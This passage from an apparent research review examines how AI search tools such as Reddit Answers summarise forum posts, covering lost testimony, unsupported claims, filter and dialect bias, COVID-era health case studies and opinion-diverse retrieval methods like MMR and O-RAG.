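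It would also help to know what people see without the tool. Reddit normally shows high-scoring comments first, and someone in a hurry may read only the top few. An answer drawn from seven communities might show that person more views than those few comments would, but almost certainly fewer than the whole thread.

### From "I did this" to "you could do this"

The selected comments lose most of their personal voice when the model rewrites them. Goyal and colleagues took a sample of 1,000 questions and compared the comments Reddit Answers quoted with the answers it wrote from them. They also put the questions to two general-purpose OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5, which had to search the web before answering.

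| Share of words | Reddit comments | Reddit Answers | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person singular ("I", "my") | 3.3% | 0.06% | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| All personal pronouns | 9.5% | 3.8% | 4.1% | 4.8% |
| Words about the past | 2.7% | 0.9% | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| Hedging | 4.0% | 4.7% | 3.2% | 4.1% |
| Certainty | 1.5% | 1.3% | 1.0% | 0.9% |

First-person singular words fall from about one word in 30 to one in 1,750. Reddit Answers has the lowest rate of the three systems, even though it is the only one built entirely on people's own accounts. GPT-5's rate may be higher just because the model refers to itself, for instance when offering more help, which doesn't convey anyone's experience.

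The change can turn a true statement into a doubtful one. In an invented example, a customer writes, "I asked for the retention department and they waived my fee," which the answer turns into "Ask for the retention department, which can waive the fee." The customer reported one event accurately, but the answer implies a general policy that may not exist. Goyal and colleagues call the result "evidentiary flattening", because advice based on one person's experience reads like advice that a hundred people support. The answers contain slightly more hedging than the comments and slightly fewer words of certainty, but a reader can't tell from a word like "may" whether one person said something or many did.

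Some first-person wording has to go, because a program that wrote "I stopped taking it after a week" would be describing an experience it never had. It could instead write "one person with the same diagnosis stopped after a week", which keeps the information but contains no first-person words. The 98% drop therefore measures how often "I" and "my" disappear, and the share of personal accounts that lose their attribution could be much lower.

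Reddit Answers may also preserve some testimony by quoting excerpts from comments, which can be personal, as the heroin comment was. The 0.06% rate is so low that the count probably excluded these quotations. If so, readers who look at the quotations would see more testimony than the figure suggests, though what the testimony appears to show would still depend on the surrounding text.

Rewriting also adds claims that the comments don't support. Goyal and colleagues split answers into single claims and had two programs check 2,000 of them against the quoted comments, the other listed sources and similar comments in the retrieved threads. One program flagged 28.8% of the claims as unsupported and the other flagged 11.0%. Only 8.7% were flagged by both, so the true rate is quite uncertain. Both programs flagged claims at the highest rate in finance.

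### Other models seldom cited Reddit

The two OpenAI models rarely cited Reddit. When searching was optional, GPT-4o-mini searched for 3.6% of the questions and GPT-5 for 20.0%, so they answered most requests for advice from what they had learned in training. When Goyal and colleagues made them search, none of GPT-4o-mini's 2,105 citations pointed to Reddit and only seven of GPT-5's 2,065 did. Across both conditions, Reddit received 18 of 4,932 citations, or 0.4%. The models cited institutions such as the US tax authority, Britain's National Health Service and the Mayo Clinic much more often.

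These figures describe model versions from July 2024 and August 2025, which Goyal and colleagues accessed through OpenAI's developer interface. Newer models and consumer products such as ChatGPT may behave differently. Reddit's share of citations was about twice as high in the audit of Google's AI Overviews and far higher in Gemini's research reports, although those audits covered other subjects.

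As with OpenAI's research agent, we can't tell from a low citation count why the posts are missing. One possible reason is that the site keeps search engines out, and this could become more important. According to Vargas (2026), in *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google*, Reddit planned to start testing a login-only mode in late 2026, partly to stop AI companies from copying its content. If outside systems lose access, Reddit Answers will be one of the few AI tools that can draw on these threads, and how it chooses among comments will matter more.

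### What summaries do to readers' sense of the majority

Goyal and colleagues worry that an answer in one voice makes a divided discussion look like a consensus, but they didn't test how readers interpret the answers. They instead cite an experiment by Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026), in *Narratives and Perspectives*, in which 144 people read simulated discussion threads on political topics. Some saw an AI prose summary of the arguments, and some saw the percentages of commenters who agreed and disagreed.

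The prose summaries made polarised threads look more balanced than they were, and readers changed their opinions less, which is almost the opposite of the effect that Goyal and colleagues fear. The percentages made readers conform more to the majority view than reading the comments alone did. A designer who adds percentages to correct the false impression of balance therefore risks increasing conformity.

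Reddit Answers resembles the prose summaries, but it's unclear whether it would have the same effect. A summary that lays out the arguments on each side can make a small minority look like half of the participants. Reddit Answers first selects comments by score, which may remove the minority's comments before the summary is written. Its users also mostly want advice, and they may not read the answer as a report on what Redditors believe.

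The reduced opinion change isn't clearly harmful. A summary that reduces the crowd's influence could protect readers when the crowd is wrong. The percentages, like any count of forum opinion, may be unrepresentative because commenters may not be typical and marketers can add accounts.

The setting was artificial. GPT-4.5 wrote the threads, the participants were all in the United States, and the experiment fixed their reading time, as the CHI 2026 map's review of *Narratives and Perspectives* points out. Still, a larger experiment, with 2,004 people, also found that AI summaries can shift opinion. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Spiro, 2025), participants who saw an AI summary on mock search pages about publicly debated issues moved towards its position.

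The order in which people read things seems to matter a great deal. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal, Chandrasekharan and two colleagues, 2026) tested this in a separate experiment on Amazon products. The 278 participants saw a product description, then either an AI summary of customer reviews or some of the reviews themselves, and then the other. The researchers had altered some of the summaries so that they sometimes conflicted with the reviews.

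AI summaries had more influence when people read them first, whereas reviews had about the same influence in either position. When the two conflicted, people sided more with the reviews, contrary to what Wang and colleagues had predicted. Participants also said they found the reviews more helpful, even when the summary had affected them more.

AI search puts the summary first, where it has the most influence. The result for reviews suggests that reading the original comments afterwards could correct a misleading answer, provided that people open the links. Summaries may also make people less inclined to join the discussion. In two experiments on simulated social media, Heseltine, Bail and colleagues (2026, *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement*) found that summaries led people to write better comments but engage less. Govers and colleagues found no significant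 effect on people's willingness to join in. If engagement does fall on real forums, Reddit Answers will have fewer new comments to draw on, including late replies saying that the old advice no longer works.

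## Whose accounts are lost, and when forums were right or wrong

Reddit Answers seldom uses comments that readers have voted down, whoever wrote them. Other filters depend on wording, which varies between communities, so they can unintentionally remove more from one group than from another. Most of the evidence on this concerns filters that clean training data or moderate posts, while tests of retrieval are fewer and more recent.

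### Text filters and minority groups

The best-known example is the filtering of C4, a large collection of web pages used to train language models. Its makers dropped every page that contained any word on a list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep those words out of a search engine's suggestions. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, used a program to estimate which variety of English each page was in. The blocklist had removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in "Hispanic-aligned" English, but only 6.2% of those in "White-aligned" English. Only 31% of the removed pages they sampled fell into largely sexual categories, and others were about medicine, science or law.

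The dialect percentages are rough. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) had three native speakers of African American Language (another name for the same variety) read pages that the same program had assigned to it. The speakers recognised features of the variety in 44.7% of the pages where the program's confidence was 50–60%, but in only 23% of those where it was at least 90%. Many of the pages where they recognised none were lists of search terms and musicians' names. Part of the 42% may therefore be pages that mention rappers rather than pages by Black writers.

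Deas and colleagues also ran 16 newer filters on web text and found that 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than White Mainstream English. This test relied on the same program to sort the text, so it has the same weakness.

All of this affects what a model learns in training, but a page missing from C4 can still turn up in a search, and a RAG system can quote it.

Moderation software has a more direct effect on retrieval, because a search can't find a post that a forum has deleted. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services. In one experiment they changed only the word for a social group in each sentence, so any change in the hate-speech score came from that word. Words for LGBTQIA+ people raised the score in every service. Words for Black people and women had comparatively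 small effects, and words for Latinx people usually scored lower than "white". The services also missed a lot of hate speech that avoids slurs. A forum that relies on them can therefore delete a gay user's reply to an insult and leave the insult up.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gaps. Llama-Guard, a safety model from Meta, flagged 38.1% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 21.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. It flagged 95.9% of sentences that mentioned Central America and 26.2% of those that mentioned other regions. These rates are high partly because every sentence had already set off at least one training-data filter. The sentences also differed in more than the group or region they mentioned. A blocklist of sexual terms had caught 99.3% of the Central American sentences, so sexual content may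 explain their high rate more than the region does.

Two students then read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the share could be lower for filtered text in general. The students would have kept some sentences because they contained practical information or first-person testimony, which are also the main reasons for keeping forum posts.

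### Dialect at the search step

The most relevant retrieval test concerns how questions are worded. In *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026) tested whether six search programs could find the doctor's answer to each patient's question among 112,165 answers from an online health service. A search scores 1/r if it ranks the right answer in place r, so first place scores 1 and second place scores 0.5.

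Software rewrote 4,999 of the questions to include features of African American Language. All six programs scored lower on the rewritten versions, by 0.023 to 0.051 on average. A score would drop by 0.05 if the right result moved from first place to second for one question in ten. With real patients' questions the gap was wider, at 0.034 to 0.091, and statistically clear for five of the six programs. Both comparisons have flaws, since the rewriting added some errors and the two groups of real patients asked about different things. But the gap was in the same direction in both, and translating the questions into mainstream English before searching didn't eliminate it.

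For filtering, it matters more whether a post in African American Language ranks lower when someone searches in mainstream English, but Tang and colleagues didn't test that. A similarity search compares two texts, so it would be surprising if dialect affected the ranking only when it was in the query. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) cites work by Cao and colleagues in which embedding-based search favoured formal writing, which would put most forum posts at a disadvantage.

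Some evidence points the other way. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, found that an embedding model gave tweets in African American Language and their mainstream rewrites an average similarity of 0.92, compared with 0.41 for unrelated texts. The model's embeddings clearly captured the pairs' shared meaning. A text may still miss the top five results when thousands of other documents are ranked, because a small drop in similarity can lower it by many places.

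The gap between formal and everyday language can be far larger than these dialect gaps. *Where Does Retrieval Fail?* (2026) reports that, in a test of farming advice in Bengali, embedding-based search found 97% of the relevant material in its top ten results for formal questions about safety, but 9.3% for questions in farmers' colloquial language. Keyword search results varied much less between the two sets of questions. The sets also differed in subject, so wording may not explain the whole difference.

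Ranking can also push down documents about a particular group of people. *Towards FairRAG* (Tikoo, 2026) reports a small test in which women's biographies made up half the collection but got 12.5% of the exposure in ordinary search results.

### Periods after COVID-19 vaccination

A single case can show losses from filtering that averages across groups don't. In early 2021, people began reporting online that their periods had been late or unusually heavy after a COVID-19 vaccination. The same discussions included the claim that the vaccines made women infertile. Researchers later investigated both.

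Four studies measured the change in cycle length. The largest, an international study by Edelman and colleagues described in the review *Menstrual disorders following COVID-19 vaccination*, compared vaccinated with unvaccinated people. *Covid-19 vaccination and menstrual cycle length in the Apple Women's Health Study* compared cycles before and after vaccination. *Associations Among Menstrual Cycle Length, Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19), and Vaccination* also covered infection. Boniface, Darney and colleagues (2025) studied the flu vaccine in *Menstrual Cycle Length Changes Following Vaccination Against Influenza Alone or With COVID-19*.

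| What happened during the cycle | People in the study | Average change in cycle length |
|---|---|---|
| First COVID-19 vaccine dose (Edelman) | 19,622 | +0.71 days |
| Second dose (Edelman) | 19,622 | +0.56 days |
| First dose of an mRNA vaccine (Apple) | 9,652 | +0.50 days |
| Second dose of an mRNA vaccine (Apple) | 9,652 | +0.39 days |
| Single dose of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine (Apple) | 9,652 | +1.26 days |
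| COVID-19 infection in unvaccinated people | 6,514 | +1.45 days |
| Flu vaccine, with or without a COVID-19 vaccine | 1,501 | Less than +1 day |

In the Apple study, cycles returned to their earlier average length after vaccination. Alvergne, Woon and Male (2022), in *Effect of COVID-19 vaccination on the timing and flow of menstrual periods*, followed 79 people and found the same reversal, while periods were not delayed among those on hormonal contraception. By 2025, Payne, Edelman and colleagues, in *Older adolescents and young adults may be at higher risk*, described a small, temporary increase in adults' cycle length as a consistent finding.

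An average delay of 0.7 days can include much longer delays for some people. The average would be 0.7 days, for example, if one person in ten had a period a week late and nobody else was affected. Real cycles are more complicated, and some studies in the review found shorter cycles as well as longer ones. So someone whose period came a week late could be reporting it accurately, even though a typical change was too small to notice.

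The infertility claim was false. Couples conceived at about the same rate whether or not they had had the vaccine.

Filtering by source can't separate these two claims, because they came from the same sites and often the same threads. Blocking those sites removes both, and a re-ranker that gives every user-generated post a weight of 0.40 marks both down equally. A tone filter could easily do worse than either. It would drop the accurate report, "my period was nine days late and I was scared", because it is subjective, and keep the false claim, "the vaccine causes infertility", because it reads like a plain statement of fact.

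A claim check would distinguish them today. In early 2021, it would have found hardly any studies of either, so a checker that rejects claims for lack of evidence would have rejected both.

The claims differed in what the writers could have observed. A woman knows when her period is late, but she can't know from one late period that the vaccine caused it, because periods are sometimes late anyway. Nobody could have observed permanent infertility a few weeks after a vaccination. Without settling the science, a system could have used that difference to say that many people were reporting late periods, that no study had yet established the cause, and that the infertility claim went well beyond anything the writers could have seen.

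Passing on true reports also has a downside. Alvergne and colleagues note that some people hesitated to get vaccinated because of reports about menstrual bleeding. An answer that repeated those reports without giving the size of the change might have added to the hesitation. But an answer that denied any effect would have been wrong, and anyone who had just had a late period would have had good reason to distrust its other claims about vaccines. A better answer would have given the size of the change once researchers knew it, and added that infection had a similar effect.

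### Long Covid

Official sources were mostly silent in the periods case, but with long Covid the early official account was wrong. McCorkell, Assaf and colleagues (2021) recall in *Patient-Led Research Collaborative* that in the first months of the pandemic, the public heard that most people would recover within two weeks. Many patients were still ill long after that. An April 2020 *New York Times* article about slow recovery brought thousands of people to an online support group.

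*LOng COvid Multidisciplinary consortium Optimising Treatments and servIces acrOss the NHS (LOCOMOTION)*, the plan for a British research project, says that patients first characterised the illness in online communities after health professionals had disbelieved or dismissed them. Many of the patients were health professionals themselves. The name "long Covid" also came from patients. Callard and Perego (2021), in *How and why patients made Long Covid*, trace its path from Twitter through the press to doctors and policymakers within a few months. (Both authors had the illness, so they are witnesses as well as historians.)

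If someone in May 2020 had asked an AI system why they were still breathless after six weeks, a system restricted to official pages would probably have repeated the two-week figure or suggested some other cause. One that could read patients' posts might have found hundreds of people with the same complaint. But finding those posts would have been difficult even with nothing blocked, because the name "long COVID" didn't exist yet or had barely begun to spread, and the system would have had to match patients' descriptions instead.

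The posts showed that many people were still ill, but they couldn't show how common this was, because people with lingering symptoms joined the support groups and people who had recovered had no reason to. Measuring that required surveys and comparison groups.

### Dangerous advice, and why cases give no error rate

Forums can also be badly wrong about health. One Reddit post urged people to replace their prescribed medication with high doses of kratom. Anyone who did so risked both withdrawal and the effects of the kratom. The advice is on record, but finding out who followed it is much harder, because people who are harmed rarely note which thread they read.

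This biases collections of cases in favor of forums. Patients who turned out to be right about long Covid have published their story in medical journals, but most people who gave up a useful drug on a stranger's advice haven't. The bias can also run in the other direction, because a bizarre error such as the glue advice gets far more press coverage than correct answers do.

Even a balanced set of cases wouldn't give an error rate. Two forums might each produce 1,000 medical claims in a year, with 20 true on one and 900 true on the other. Someone looking back could still find a patient who was right before the doctors, and a dangerous mistake, on both forums. The cases show that each outcome is possible, but a designer needs to know how often each occurs, which requires counting the forgotten claims as well.

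To measure how often forums are right about health, researchers could collect every health claim from a sample of threads on a fixed date, before anyone knew which would hold up. A few years later, experts could judge all the claims without knowing where they came from. Doing the same with official pages would show how much more accurate those were. Researchers could also give more weight to claims that search systems retrieve often, since a false claim in a thread that no system retrieves does little harm to AI answers.

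### Testimonial injustice

The long Covid patients' complaint that doctors should have believed them was partly moral. In her 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice*, the philosopher Miranda Fricker called this kind of wrong testimonial injustice. It occurs when a hearer gives a speaker less credence than they deserve because of prejudice about who the speaker is. Her central example is the trial in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where a white jury disbelieves a truthful Black defendant. The jury wrongs him as someone who knows what happened, and it also reaches the wrong verdict.

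Applied to AI search, the argument is that institutions have tended to disbelieve some groups, so the official record leaves out much of what those groups know. Members of these groups share that knowledge with each other on forums instead. A system that relies on the official record and discounts forums would then reproduce the effect of that disbelief in its answers to everyone.

The obvious reply is that Fricker's definition requires prejudice, and discounting anonymous posts isn't prejudice. The system usually has no information about who wrote a post, so it discounts posts by a retired surgeon and a peptide seller equally. Because some posts are planted, caution about unverified text is an ordinary judgement about evidence.

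This reply is good only if the system has no information about who is speaking, and people often describe themselves when they write about their lives. Models respond to those descriptions. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a guessing game in which the description of the speaker was the only part of the evidence that changed.

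The game has two urns, one with mostly red chips and one with mostly blue, and a model has to work out which urn a chip came from. Another participant draws a chip from the same urn and reports its colour, and the model must estimate the report's reliability, meaning how likely it is to be true. A report with a reliability of 1 is as good as seeing the chip, while one with a reliability of ½ is no better than a guess between the two colours. Arnold and colleagues varied only the description of the other participant.

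In the configuration with the widest gap, the model set the report aside as worthless in 46% of sessions when the participant was Black and 9% when the participant was white. When it did assess the report, it trusted the Black participant slightly more. An audit that looked only at those cases would therefore have missed the problem. The formula for average trust shows why:

average trust = d − π × (d − ½)

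Here d is the reliability the model assigns when it assesses the report, and π is the share of sessions in which it declines to assess it. Suppose d is 0.70 for both participants, so the model treats them identically whenever it makes a judgement. Average trust is still about 0.68 for the white participant and 0.61 for the Black participant.

Arnold and colleagues think this happens because developers train models to keep race out of their judgements, and discarding the report is an easy way to comply. If so, the model isn't prejudiced in Fricker's sense, but it still discards the Black participant's evidence five times as often. Warning the models that reports are sometimes inaccurate made them discard reports about twice as often. Playing twelve rounds and telling the model after each one whether the report had been true worked better, reducing the racial gap in trust to under 0.02 in four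 of five configurations. That would be hard to do on a forum, where usually nobody finds out whether a post was true.

The reply also works less well for people who have nowhere else to speak. A rule that discounts every anonymous post does little harm to a surgeon who can publish in a journal, but more to a patient whose doctor has written "anxiety" in the notes and whose own account exists only in a support group. The rule is not itself prejudiced, but its effects depend on other people's prejudice. Whether that counts as testimonial injustice is mostly a question of definition, and a designer can take the unequal effect seriously either way.

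The urn game also shows the difference between discounting a report and deleting it. Doubts about anonymous posts might justify assigning them a reliability of 0.6 instead of 0.9. Blocking the site is equivalent to assigning exactly 0.5, which is likely to be justified only for a forum full of planted text. That may be a fair description of forums about some supplements, but probably not of a support group with active moderators.

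### Who uses these sites

Forums leave people out too, so keeping them does not guarantee that a system will include the groups institutions ignore. In Pew Research Center's *Americans' Social Media Use 2025* (2025), a survey of 5,022 adults, 26% said they used Reddit. About four in ten college graduates used it, compared with 15% of people with no education beyond high school. Young people, men and Democrats were also more likely to use it. A system that relied on Reddit for Americans' views would underrepresent older people and those with no education beyond high school.

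Another 2025 survey, Verasight's *Fewer than half of Americans use Reddit*, put the share at 45%. The margin of error is about three points, so chance can't explain the difference, but recruitment may explain some of it. Pew Research Center drew its sample from home addresses and let people answer on paper or by phone. Verasight recruited some of its panel through online advertising and text messages, which probably reach people who spend more time online.

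In the Pew survey, 45% of white adults used Instagram, compared with 54% of Black, 58% of Asian and 62% of Hispanic adults. The eight-site blocklist that Zhang and colleagues tested includes both Reddit and Instagram. Blocking Reddit probably removes relatively more posts by graduates and men, and blocking Instagram relatively more by Black, Asian and Hispanic people. This is only a rough guide, because many people read these sites without posting, and neither survey measured who writes the posts.

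## Retrieving the range of opinions

A system that blocks no sites can still give its model five posts that all take the same side. Search programs rank documents by how well each one matches the question, regardless of whether the results repeat or contradict one another.

### Why an ordinary search misses opposing views

Suppose a seller asks what others think of a new listing fee. One forum post calls the fee a disgrace and another defends it. The posts use similar words, so their embeddings are close to each other and to the question's. If the system passes only the five closest posts to the model, small differences in wording and the number of complaints determine whether the defence is included.

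Embeddings record the subject of a text much better than the side it takes. Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, tested how well three embedding models retrieved arguments that supported or attacked a given claim. In one test, 39.7% of the results from the strongest model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, were on the right subject but the wrong side. Removing the stance word, such as "attacking", hardly changed the model's similarity scores. A re-ranker reduced the error rate only to 38.5%.

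Sparacino and colleagues achieved a much larger improvement by training the model on arguments for and against the same claims, which reduced the error rate to 2%. But the model also began to match words like "refutes" at the expense of the subject, and on another test set the share of off-topic arguments rose from 5.6% to 12.9%. A more varied set of training examples partly corrected this. So a search model can learn to find a particular side when someone asks for it, but a seller who asks what others think hasn't specified a side.

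Opposing views can also be too far apart for a single query embedding to be close to both. One seller may defend the fee because it pays for fraud checks, while another writes about cash flow in slow months, and the two posts share few words. In *Beyond Single Embeddings*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that four search models did worse on questions with several correct answers when the documents containing those answers were further apart. They then trained a model to produce several query embeddings in turn. On artificial data with widely separated targets, it found every target every time, while a model with one query embedding found them all at most 21% of the time. On two sets of real questions, the relative gains were only 4% and 21%. Those questions were factual, so the gains for opinions could be quite different.

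### How often a search finds every side

Chen and Choi (2024), in *Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives*, built the BERDS benchmark to measure how well retrieval captures the range of opinions on a question. Its 3,208 contentious questions, such as whether ChatGPT will do more harm than good, come from debate sites and opinion surveys. Each question has an average of 2.3 positions, many of them written by GPT-4. The main score, MRecall, is 1 for a question if the top five passages include every listed position and 0 otherwise. This is stricter than perspective coverage, since a search that found one of two positions for every question would have a coverage of 50% but an MRecall of zero.

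The best search program found every position for 39.5% of the questions when searching Sphere, a snapshot of the web with 906 million passages. The best result on Wikipedia was 17.9%. When the programs found only one side of a two-sided question, it was usually the side that answered "yes". When Chen and Choi replaced the question with a statement of one side, the programs also tended to return passages that agreed with that statement.

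These results seem to cluster on one side more than chance would explain. In the best run, 67% of the passages, or about three in every five, expressed one of the listed positions. If each of three passages were equally likely to take either side, both sides would appear 75% of the time. Some questions get hardly any relevant passages and others have more than two positions, which probably explains some but not all of the gap between 75% and the observed 39.5%.

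Most of the missing views were on the web. When Chen and Choi pooled the top 100 passages from several search programs, the pool contained every position for 89.2% of the questions on Sphere, compared with 62.7% on Wikipedia. The 89.2% is probably somewhat high. A language model judged whether each passage contained a given position, and its scores against human labels imply that it wrongly said yes for about 7% of the passages that lacked it. With hundreds of passages per question, a few such errors could easily make a pool appear to contain every position when it didn't.

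An earlier benchmark, PIR, tests whether a search can find a perspective that the user names. Zhao, Chen and colleagues built it in *Beyond Relevance* (2024) from six existing datasets, writing versions of each query that differ only in perspective, such as "find a claim that supports" and "find a claim that opposes". Their score, p-Recall, averages the success rate over the versions. The best program they tested averaged 44.3% with five results.

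Zhao and colleagues also tried neutral queries on debate topics. About 58.5% of the relevant documents that the programs found were on the supporting side, even though the collection had equal numbers for and against. On news topics, every program returned more articles from right-wing outlets than from left-wing or centrist ones, again from a balanced collection. The 58.5% lean is fairly small and would seldom keep the other side out of five relevant results by itself, so the clustering in BERDS must have other causes too.

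Newer programs have a similar weakness. Song, Kim and Kim (2026), in *MULTI3IR*, took 104,916 questions from Stack Exchange and had GPT-5-mini list the perspectives in the users' answers, about five per question. They tested three recent search models on a subset that people had checked. Without extra training, the models' top ten results covered at most 39.5% of the perspectives. (This is average coverage, so its match with the BERDS figure is a coincidence.) When the researchers searched for each perspective separately, coverage rose to between 70% and 72%. The models could therefore find many of the missing documents, but not from the original question alone.

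Their remedy adds five small learned adjustments to the model's internal representation of the question, producing five different query embeddings. The system takes results from each in turn. Coverage in the top ten results rose to between 56% and 59%.

However, most of these perspectives are aspects of a question rather than sides in a dispute. For example, one perspective on "Why are so few foods blue?" concerns pigments in nature and another concerns how people perceive blue food, and a reader can accept both. The same search models covered 65% to 89% of the positions in one part of BERDS without extra training, but they searched a far smaller collection than Sphere and were scored on ten results instead of five. This result therefore doesn't show that search has solved the problem Chen and Choi described.

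### Maximal marginal relevance

The standard way to make search results more varied is maximal marginal relevance (MMR), which Carbonell and Goldstein introduced in 1998. The system chooses documents one at a time and gives each remaining candidate this score:

score = λ × similarity to the question − (1 − λ) × highest similarity to any document already chosen

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. At 1 the formula gives the ordinary ranking, and lower values penalise repetition more.

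Suppose the system has already chosen a complaint about the listing fee. The table compares three candidates for the next place, with invented similarities.

| Candidate | Similarity to question | Similarity to chosen post | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A post defending the fee | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.05 | 0.375 |
| A post repeating the complaint | 0.8 | 0.95 | −0.075 | 0.363 |
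| A less relevant post about another fee | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.35 |

With equal weights, the opposing post ranks below the less relevant one because it uses the same words as the complaint. Agrawal and colleagues object to MMR for this reason. Raising λ above about 0.71 puts the opposing post ahead of the less relevant one, but at 0.75 the repeated complaint has nearly the same score as the opposing post. No value of λ will separate these two reliably, because the formula doesn't account for which side a post takes.

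Chen and Choi tested MMR on eight combinations of search program and corpus. Only four showed an increase in the share of questions for which the search found every position, and the largest increase was from 30.6% to 33.6%. They chose λ by testing several values, which a designer who keeps the default wouldn't do. The default can also worsen retrieval on factual questions. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that MMR with equal weights lowered recall, a measure of how much of the needed evidence the search found, from 0.887 to 0.775 on 250 biomedical questions.

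Another approach is to have a language model generate several positions and search for each. This helped in six of Chen and Choi's eight combinations, though again by only a few percentage points. In Song, Kim and Kim's newer test, a model trained to write such queries changed coverage in the top ten by less than three points. This approach is also least useful for finding a new first-hand report, since a model can't generate a view it has never encountered.

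Embeddings are a poor way to check whether these methods have worked, for the same reason that they are a poor basis for MMR. *DIVERGE* (2026) therefore splits long answers into separate viewpoints and measures how many don't overlap. This measure is closer to what a reader would call a range of opinion than the average distance between embeddings, which Zhang and colleagues used in their blocking test.

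### Converging on a fact or on a distribution

Agrawal and colleagues think the difficulty starts with what designers want a search to do. Their argument concerns what should happen as evidence accumulates. Let θ stand for whatever the question is about, and let P(θ | D) be the probabilities that a system should assign to its possible values after reading a corpus D. As D grows:

factual question: P(θ | D) → a single point, the true value

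opinion question: P(θ | D) → the distribution of opinion in the population

For the two tax questions, that means giving one corporate tax rate but reporting the range of small business owners' views. Suppose 60% of owners dislike a policy. A random sample of ten owners would estimate that share with a margin of error of about 30 percentage points, and a sample of 1,000 would reduce the margin to about three. The larger sample gives a more precise estimate, but it would still show that about 40% of owners don't dislike the policy.

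RAG systems usually aim to retrieve whatever most reduces uncertainty about the answer. When the question is about opinions, this favours posts that all agree, because they leave the least uncertainty. Agrawal and colleagues want retrieval to reduce uncertainty about how opinions are divided while preserving the disagreement in the retrieved posts.

The argument depends on the documents being a fair sample, since more posts from one forum only give a more precise estimate of what that forum's members write. It also does not provide a way for a system to determine which kind of question it has received.

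### Measuring the distance between two sets of opinions

Agrawal and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance to test whether a search has preserved the division of opinion. It measures the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the share of documents moved multiplied by how far they move. They score each opinion from −30 for strongly negative to +30 for strongly positive, so the maximum distance is 60.

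The following example uses three of those scores.

| Opinion score | Share of corpus | Share of retrieved set |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | 40% | 80% |
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| +20 | 40% | 0% |

The retrieved set has 40 percentage points too much at −20 and 40 too little at +20. Moving that 40% across the 40-point gap makes the two distributions match, so the distance is 0.4 × 40 = 16.

Counting positions would miss much of this. The retrieved set contains two of the three positions, so its coverage is 67%, even though it leaves out one side entirely. A set split evenly between −20 and +20, with nothing neutral, would also have a coverage of 67%, but it would represent the dispute fairly well, and its distance from the corpus would be only 4.

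Even a perfectly fair search wouldn't score zero, because twenty documents picked at random from the example corpus would typically be about 3.5 away from zero.

### How opinion-aware retrieval works

Agrawal and colleagues built a system called Opinion-Aware RAG, or O-RAG, to show that a search can get closer to the corpus. Most of the work happens before anyone asks a question:

1. A language model reads a sample of posts and lists the topics on which people have opinions. For the sellers' forum this gave 98 topics, arranged in three levels from general to specific.
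2. The model reads every post and, for each topic in it, records whether the opinion is positive or negative, how strong it is, how much it matters to the business and which emotions it expresses. It also notes whether the evidence is personal experience, hearsay or data.
3. The system adds what it knows about the author, such as revenue band, years of selling and region.
4. It splits each post into one document per topic, with these labels in the text. A post that praises the moderators and attacks the fees becomes two documents.
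5. It indexes the new documents. When a question arrives, it retrieves the best matches by embedding and keyword and passes them to a model that writes the answer.

The system changes what the search has to match and then searches in the ordinary way. The last step doesn't count opinions or try to balance them. The system has to process every post in advance, so it suits a company with its own forum better than a service that queries someone else's search engine.

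Agrawal and colleagues tested O-RAG on about 10,000 documents from a sellers' forum and on 6,256 reviews of three hotels. In each test, they compared it with an ordinary RAG system that had the same source material. The last column below shows how many of 20 retrieved posts would have to move from −20 to +20 to produce the improvement.

| Collection | Distance, ordinary RAG | Distance, O-RAG | Reduction | Equivalent posts out of 20 |
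|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers' forum | 8.87 | 7.24 | 18% | 0.8 |
| Hotel in Las Vegas | 15.31 | 9.17 | 40% | 3.1 |
| Hotel in Bangkok | 19.15 | 14.54 | 24% | 2.3 |
| Hotel in Honolulu | 12.88 | 6.75 | 48% | 3.1 |

The hotel results are substantial. The forum improvement amounts to less than one post in 20 and has the weakest statistical support. Agrawal and colleagues report it as significant with 10, 40 and 60 retrieved documents, but not with 20, the number used for the 18% figure.

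Much of the gain seems to come from splitting the posts. In one version of the forum test, splitting without any opinion labels raised the spread of sentiment from 9.1 to 13.1, while the full system reached only 11.6. When a different model did the labelling, the full system did better than splitting alone. Splitting probably helps because a document about one topic is easier to match. The share of retrieved documents that mentioned the topic of the question rose from 24.8% to 35.4%, so about 65% still did not mention it.

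Five of the authors' colleagues then compared pairs of answers to 48 questions about the forum without knowing which system had written which. They had to choose the answer that better reflected a diverse and holistic range of opinions, and they chose O-RAG's in 38 of the 48 pairs (79.2%, with a margin of error from 65% to 90%). This shows that O-RAG's answers seemed more diverse, but it doesn't show that they were more accurate.

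For example, when asked what sellers think of the forum's moderators, O-RAG answered that views were mixed but generally positive. The ordinary system reported that its search results contained no clear feedback on whether moderators resolve problems. A reader looking for a range of opinion would choose the first answer, but couldn't tell from these answers whether most sellers actually like the moderators.

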